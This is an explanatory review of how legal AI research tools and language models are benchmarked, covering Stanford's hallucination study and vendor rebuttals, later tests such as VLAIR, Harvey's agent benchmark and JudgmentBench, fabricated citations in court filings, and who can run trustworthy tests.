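The first version of the study, in May 2024, had no results for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had refused the team access to it three times, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reports that the company objected to the team using this product to research primary law. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) adds that the study quoted the "nearly zero" remark without explaining that it was about the Westlaw product.

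These were fair objections. Thomson Reuters then gave the team access to Westlaw, and they added its results a week after the first version. Westlaw's hallucination rate was about twice that of the product the company had called unsuitable.

Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate. Error rates of around 10% in ordinary use and 33% on the Stanford questions could both be correct if customers mostly ask easier questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately made their question set difficult and say that it does not estimate the rate in everyday work, since only the vendors know what customers ask.

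A difficult set of questions is a reasonable way to test a promise of no hallucinations, but it is a poor predictor of how often a particular firm will get a wrong answer. An internal figure without published questions and scoring rules is no better. The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises and still hallucinated often on general research, so trick questions did not cause the high rates.

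Raghu Ramanathan, who heads Thomson Reuters's legal business, made a broader objection in Above the Law's *Beauty Is In The AI Of The Beholder*. He argued that because lawyers have to check every answer anyway, tools should be judged by how long it takes to reach a verified one. He compared two imaginary tools and preferred the one that was less accurate before checking. The first is right 95% of the time, but checking takes 25 minutes and leaves the lawyer with an accurate answer 97% of the time. The second is right 85% of the time, but checking takes 15 minutes and always leaves the lawyer with an accurate answer.

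The argument is sound, but its numbers are invented, and errors like the one about *Robers* are slow to check because someone has to read the case. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* provides some evidence about the whole process, summarising a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues with 127 law students. Students using Vincent AI, a tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. Those using OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Both tools made students much more productive.

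Lawyers do not always check the output of AI research tools. In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found false quotations in a brief that a lawyer's office had prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that the brief cited real authorities and that the lawyer had relied on staff to supervise the AI's work.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

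Both companies have since released successors to the tools that Stanford tested. Newer studies have not tested these successors on the 202 questions, so the rates of 17% and 33% apply to the older products.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) used 200 questions that law firms wrote to represent everyday research. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. Three specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. On a combined score that also covered sources and presentation, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and a group of practising lawyers scored 69%. Subtracting the accuracy scores from 100% does not give a hallucination rate, because markers could give partial credit and scored citations separately.

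Westlaw and Lexis are missing from Vals AI's results. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If weaker products are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will make the market look better than it is. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

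Ho's group tested the two market leaders again on a narrower task. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,647 yes/no questions about state unemployment insurance law, a task similar to Guha and Zambrano's searches of state codes. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, while guessing would get about 50%. Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions on the official list, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions, but 69% of its "yes" answers were right.

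The group's own tool, STARA, scored 83%. When the team found that the official list had missed some provisions, they corrected the answers only for STARA, which raised its score to 92%. The same correction might have raised the commercial tools' scores too. Westlaw also limited queries to 300 characters, so the team had to cut most of the background from their questions.

Das and colleagues tested eight researcher-built systems on European data protection law and a national civil code written in French. Depending on the system, between 8% and 48% of answers contained a hallucination. The 8% figure is doubtful because a stricter count for the same system, which should have been lower, was 17%. The search method also made a large difference. When GPT-5 wrote the answers about data protection, 20% contained a hallucination with one search method and 36% with another.

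Hallucination rates can be much lower when only completely invented cases count, a definition that would exclude Westlaw's answer about *Robers*. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found that about 25% of the citations GPT-3.5 wrote were fabricated, compared with 1.23% for early versions of GPT-4o. The rate rose again in more recent models, which also cite more cases per document.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the Stanford finding that retrieval does not eliminate false answers, but it does not include a current hallucination rate for Westlaw or Lexis.

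### Fabricated citations in court

By February 2026, lawyers or people representing themselves had submitted AI-generated hallucinations to courts in nearly 1,000 documented cases, according to LLRX. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that such hallucinations appeared in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026.

This count gives no error rate, because no one knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. A thousand bad filings would be 1% of 100,000 but only 0.05% of two million. The total also leaves out errors that no judge or opponent noticed, and it can rise just because more people use AI. According to a November 2026 news item from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Ho's research found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil suits filed this year in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases.

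## What LegalBench scores show, and tests built on lawyers' judgement

Three years after its release, LegalBench is still a routine check on new language models. Vals AI, the company that compared legal research tools in 2025, also ranks models on a public LegalBench leaderboard, which covered 151 models on 13 October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 88.56%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. GPT-3.5 was near the bottom with 64.37%.

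The top 61 models are within 5.5 points of each other, and newer versions do not always score higher. GPT-5.2, for example, scored more than three points below GPT-5. A lead of a point or two is therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another.

Vals AI names LegalBench's six types of reasoning but does not list the tasks behind its overall score. If Vals AI runs all 162 tasks and weights them equally, the score mostly reflects interpretation tasks. The score cannot be compared with the 2023 averages, because LegalBench reported those separately for each type of reasoning.

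Some low scores may have little to do with law. GPT-5 Nano scored 50.13%, below a small Llama 2 model from 2023. In the original *LegalBench* results, the small open model Vicuna-7B scored 3.9 on issue-spotting because it often replied with blanks or random characters instead of a permitted answer. Always giving the same answer would have earned about 50.

Other answers are wrong only on one reading of the question. In an example that Vals AI published, models had to say where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. One model named Rule 5, which covers later filings, and mentioned Rule 4 only in passing. It got no credit. Vals AI calls the question tricky because both rules deal with notice, and the reader has to infer that the question is about notice of the suit itself.

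### Paxton AI's 94%

Guha, Zhang and colleagues, in *There is no free benchmark* (PNAS, accepted October 2025, published July 2026), describe how a company can make a score sound better than it is. The legal AI company Paxton AI had issued a press release headlined "Paxton AI achieves 94%+ accuracy on Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The product was a citator, which lawyers use to check that a case is still good law by seeing whether later cases treat it favourably or unfavourably. This is hard to do well, and an earlier academic study had found that competing citators often disagreed and made "egregious errors".

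Paxton AI's test data covered only whether one case explicitly overruled another. LegalBench has a similar task. Courts usually overrule a case in plain words, such as "we overrule *Smith*", so a simple program that counts words and ignores their order gets nearly every answer right. A citator also has to notice when a court confines an earlier decision to its facts or rejects its reasoning without using the word "overrule", and the 94% doesn't measure that. The test also differed from Stanford's studies of hallucinations, in which the tools had to answer legal questions.

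### Leaks, wrong answer keys and prompts

Some of LegalBench's tasks had never been online before 2023, but the team put them online when it released the benchmark. Developers of later models could have collected any of the tasks from the web as training data. The documentation in *LegalBench* even lists fine-tuning (further training) on the task data as a possible use.

That makes a leak possible but does not show that any score is inflated. Researchers could measure an effect by changing the names, states and amounts in the questions about diversity jurisdiction and checking whether a model's accuracy fell. For models trained before August 2023, they could also compare tasks that were online with tasks that were not, allowing for differences in difficulty.

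Vals AI's results are a weaker sign that public benchmark questions may have leaked. In September 2025 the company found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash on several public benchmarks but trailed it by about 10% on Vals AI's private ones, which included case law and tax. On LegalBench, the two models' "thinking" versions are 0.6 points apart. Leaked questions could explain this pattern, but so could harder private tests.

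Scores on the leaderboard are so close that even a modest leak could change a model's rank substantially. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of questions it hasn't seen and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will get all of that fifth right and 80% of the rest, for a score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 84%. On the October leaderboard, those four extra points would lift it from 93rd place to about 44th.

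Mistakes in the answer key can lower a strong model's score. If 5% of the expected answers were wrong, a model that was always right would score 95%. In 2023 the LegalBench team knew of no such mistakes and promised to publish any corrections, though it warned that scanned legal documents often have missing or stray characters. Without an error rate for the key, it is hard to tell how much of the top model's 11% shortfall comes from the model's own errors.

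The LegalBench team did measure the effect of prompts. On an easy overruling task of the kind Paxton AI used, a small model's score varied by more than 20 points between the best and worst of five random sets of worked examples. GPT-3.5's scores on that task did not differ significantly between prompts. In another experiment, the team gave GPT-3.5 either just the name of a legal rule or a full statement of it. Stating the rule helped considerably on four tasks, including two on diversity jurisdiction, and made little difference or lowered scores on the others.

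Companies can exploit this. Guha and colleagues recall that Google used an unusual prompting method to report that Gemini had beaten GPT-4 on MMLU, a general knowledge test. When researchers ran both models under the same conditions, GPT-4 scored higher.

### Harvey's test of finished work

Even a clean LegalBench score would cover only short, separate exercises. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced a test of whole assignments from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. The benchmark has 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 marking criteria, or about 60 per task. It tests agents, which are language models that can open files and use software over many steps. The agent gets the client's files and an instruction of about fifty words, like a partner's request to a junior lawyer, and has to produce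 a document that a partner could review.

In one task, a client plans to buy an invented software company for $458 million. The agent has to search the company's files for contract clauses that take effect when the company changes hands, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The files include eight important contracts and other papers that may be irrelevant. Harvey planted nine legal issues in them and wrote a rubric of 57 criteria for marking the answer. The criteria range from spotting that one licence stops being exclusive after a sale to adding up the client's total financial exposure.

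An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report covering eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either of the missing two could change the price or surface after the deal closes. This argument is good for missed risks but weaker for formatting criteria, which count just as much.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* applies this rule to 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the work, and the score is the average of their two pass rates. On 19 November 2026 Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 27.08%, although it met 96.30% of the criteria.

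A pass rate of 27% therefore does not mean that the work is 27% as good as it should be. If a task has *n* independent criteria and the agent meets each with probability *p*, its chance of passing is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(pass) = pⁿ

A model with a 98% chance of meeting each of 62 criteria has about a 29% chance of meeting them all (0.98⁶²). With 60 criteria and Gemini 4 Argon's 96.3%, the chance would be about 10%. The model did much better than that, so its misses probably cluster in certain tasks, or many of the private tasks have fewer criteria.

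The rule also magnifies mistakes in the test itself. Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because no answer could satisfy them. If each was in a different task, 14% of the tasks had been impossible to pass. Vals AI also found and fixed a fault in the marking software, which had discarded tracked changes in Word files, so the judges could not see what an agent had inserted or deleted.

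The top five models scored between 23% and 27%. With 120 tasks, the highest score has a standard error of about four points, so the models' order could easily be due to chance. Neither Harvey's announcement nor Vals AI's leaderboard includes a pass rate for human lawyers. If junior lawyers also missed one criterion in fifty, they would fail most of these tasks too.

Rubrics can also miss false statements that no criterion covers. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore adds a check of each document against the client's files. It counts a hallucination as material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and one of these reduces the task's score to zero. Three language models act as judges. These are four of the results from November 2026:

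| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Of the four models, the one that met the most rubric criteria also made the most material false statements. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI use different judges and rules, so their scores are not comparable.

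### Rubrics against preferences

Testers can show a lawyer two answers to the same task and ask which is better, which is called a pairwise preference, instead of writing a rubric. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 30 tasks from an older Harvey benchmark, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in the client's favour. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences. Each lawyer used only one method on any given task.

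To see which method works better, the team needed a quality ranking that came from neither. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers, specifying that level for six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. They then checked how well each method recovered the intended ranking.

| | Rubrics | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
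| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Guessing would put 50% of pairs in the intended order. A rank correlation of 1 means that a method reproduced that order exactly, and 0 means that its ranking was uncorrelated with that order.

The preferences did so well on the second measure because the team pooled all the lawyers' judgements on each task, about 17 for each pair of levels, before calculating it. If 17 lawyers are each right 67% of the time, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling did not do the same for the rubrics, because about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. An "excellent" answer earned more points than a "good" one in 13.3% of the comparisons and fewer in 11.1%.

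Yang and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one, and that lawyers recognise qualities they cannot easily list in advance. The rubrics may also have poorly matched the six qualities in the prompts.

Length could also explain the lawyers' preference, because the intended better answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. In a follow-up, the team replaced the weaker answer in 300 pairs with a new version longer than the "excellent" one, and 12 of the lawyers judged the pairs again. Their preference for the "excellent" answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, below chance.

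To estimate how much length mattered, the team assumed that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, then:

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 
0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original 20-point advantage over chance. Some of this effect may not be bias, because a longer memo may cover more of the problem and the rewritten answers may have improved in other ways. But the result greatly weakens the case that lawyers were responding to legal quality that the rubrics had missed.

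The intended order of the answers is also only what the prompts requested. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience preferred the intended better answer 74% of the time, compared with only 56% for those with twenty years or more. The most senior lawyers may have been less careful, or they may have disagreed with the prompts about what makes an answer excellent, but the data don't show which.

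### What a preference can miss

A lawyer may prefer one answer to another even when neither is fit to send to a client. A lawyer may also prefer the answer with the more serious mistake if it is well written. Westlaw's answer that misread *Robers* cited a real case on the right subject, and finding the error required reading the case. Lawyers in the JudgmentBench study typically spent less than two minutes on a comparison, which leaves little time to check sources.

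Thomson Reuters (2026) similarly argues that yes/no criteria can hide the fact that an answer misapplies the right doctrine or cites a real authority that does not support the claim. A quick preference can hide the same faults, but a rubric at least records which criteria an answer met, so someone can check the marking later.

LegalBench's successor, LegalBench V2, also relies on lawyers' preferences, but it uses them to test automatic judges. Each judge is given two answers to a task and has to predict which one an experienced attorney would prefer. In one example, both answers summarise a court opinion for a litigator. One puts the holding after two paragraphs of procedural history and leaves out the limits the court set, while the other starts with the holding and explains how far it reaches. The organisers particularly want pairs written by attorneys rather than by AI, which would avoid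 JudgmentBench's reliance on prompts to create differences in quality. The project is still collecting tasks and data.

Automatic judges would make large tests much cheaper if they were reliable, and Harvey's benchmark already depends on them. In JudgmentBench, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended better answer 89% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. But a program that always chose the longer answer would have scored 99%, so the model's higher score does not show that it judges legal work better than they do.

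### Who can run a trustworthy test

Harvey sells the kind of tool that its own benchmark and JudgmentBench test, and it supplied the tasks for both. In the PNAS article, Guha and colleagues argue that no single group in the legal market has the money, expertise and incentives to run trustworthy public tests.

Vendors have the money and the technical staff, but they gain from choosing tasks, prompts and product versions that make their tools look good. Guha and colleagues point to Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, where favoured companies privately tested many versions of a model and released only the best results. When Thomson Reuters responded to Stanford's findings by reporting its own error rate of about 10%, outsiders could not tell how it had chosen the questions. In May 2026 Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that systems often do worse on real legal tasks than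 on traditional benchmarks. It said that attorneys judge its progress, which is a more realistic standard, but the company still runs the test.

Law firms know what lawyers ask these tools to do, but a firm that finds a better product has good reason not to tell its competitors. Public bodies could act for everyone, but most lack the technical expertise. The law also varies too much for one test to cover it. A fair test of advice on eviction might need new questions for each county every year.

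Academics are more independent, but many vendors sell only to institutions such as law firms. Paying lawyers to mark answers is also expensive, so academics often reuse existing data or rely on volunteers, as LegalBench did. Researchers get little credit for running an old test on new products, and journals usually require them to publish their questions, which can then end up in training data. The PNAS article lists LegalBench among the tests that focus narrowly on reasoning in isolation, although it shares its first author with LegalBench.

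Guha and colleagues propose a different solution for each budget. With plenty of money, an independent body could copy the US government's tests of face recognition, which began in 1994 and use private data so that vendors cannot prepare for them. With less money, universities, vendors, law firms and public bodies could share the work. If there is very little money, funders should pay for narrow tests of tools used by people who cannot afford a lawyer, since those people are least able to check the answers.

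Newer benchmarks have made part of the article's survey out of date. The article says that, apart from document discovery, no public benchmarks exist for large areas of practical work such as drafting briefs, marking up contracts and answering research questions. Since the article was accepted in October 2025, Harvey has released its 1,250 tasks, and JudgmentBench has published tasks on drafting, contract revision and research, along with the lawyers' judgements. Ho's group has also tested Westlaw and Lexis on questions about state unemployment law.

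Harvey's arrangement also meets one of the article's requirements, because outside companies run the tests on private questions, but Harvey still writes the tasks and the criteria. Most entries on the two leaderboards are general-purpose models rather than the products law firms buy, so the leaderboards would be very little help to a firm choosing between Westlaw and Lexis.
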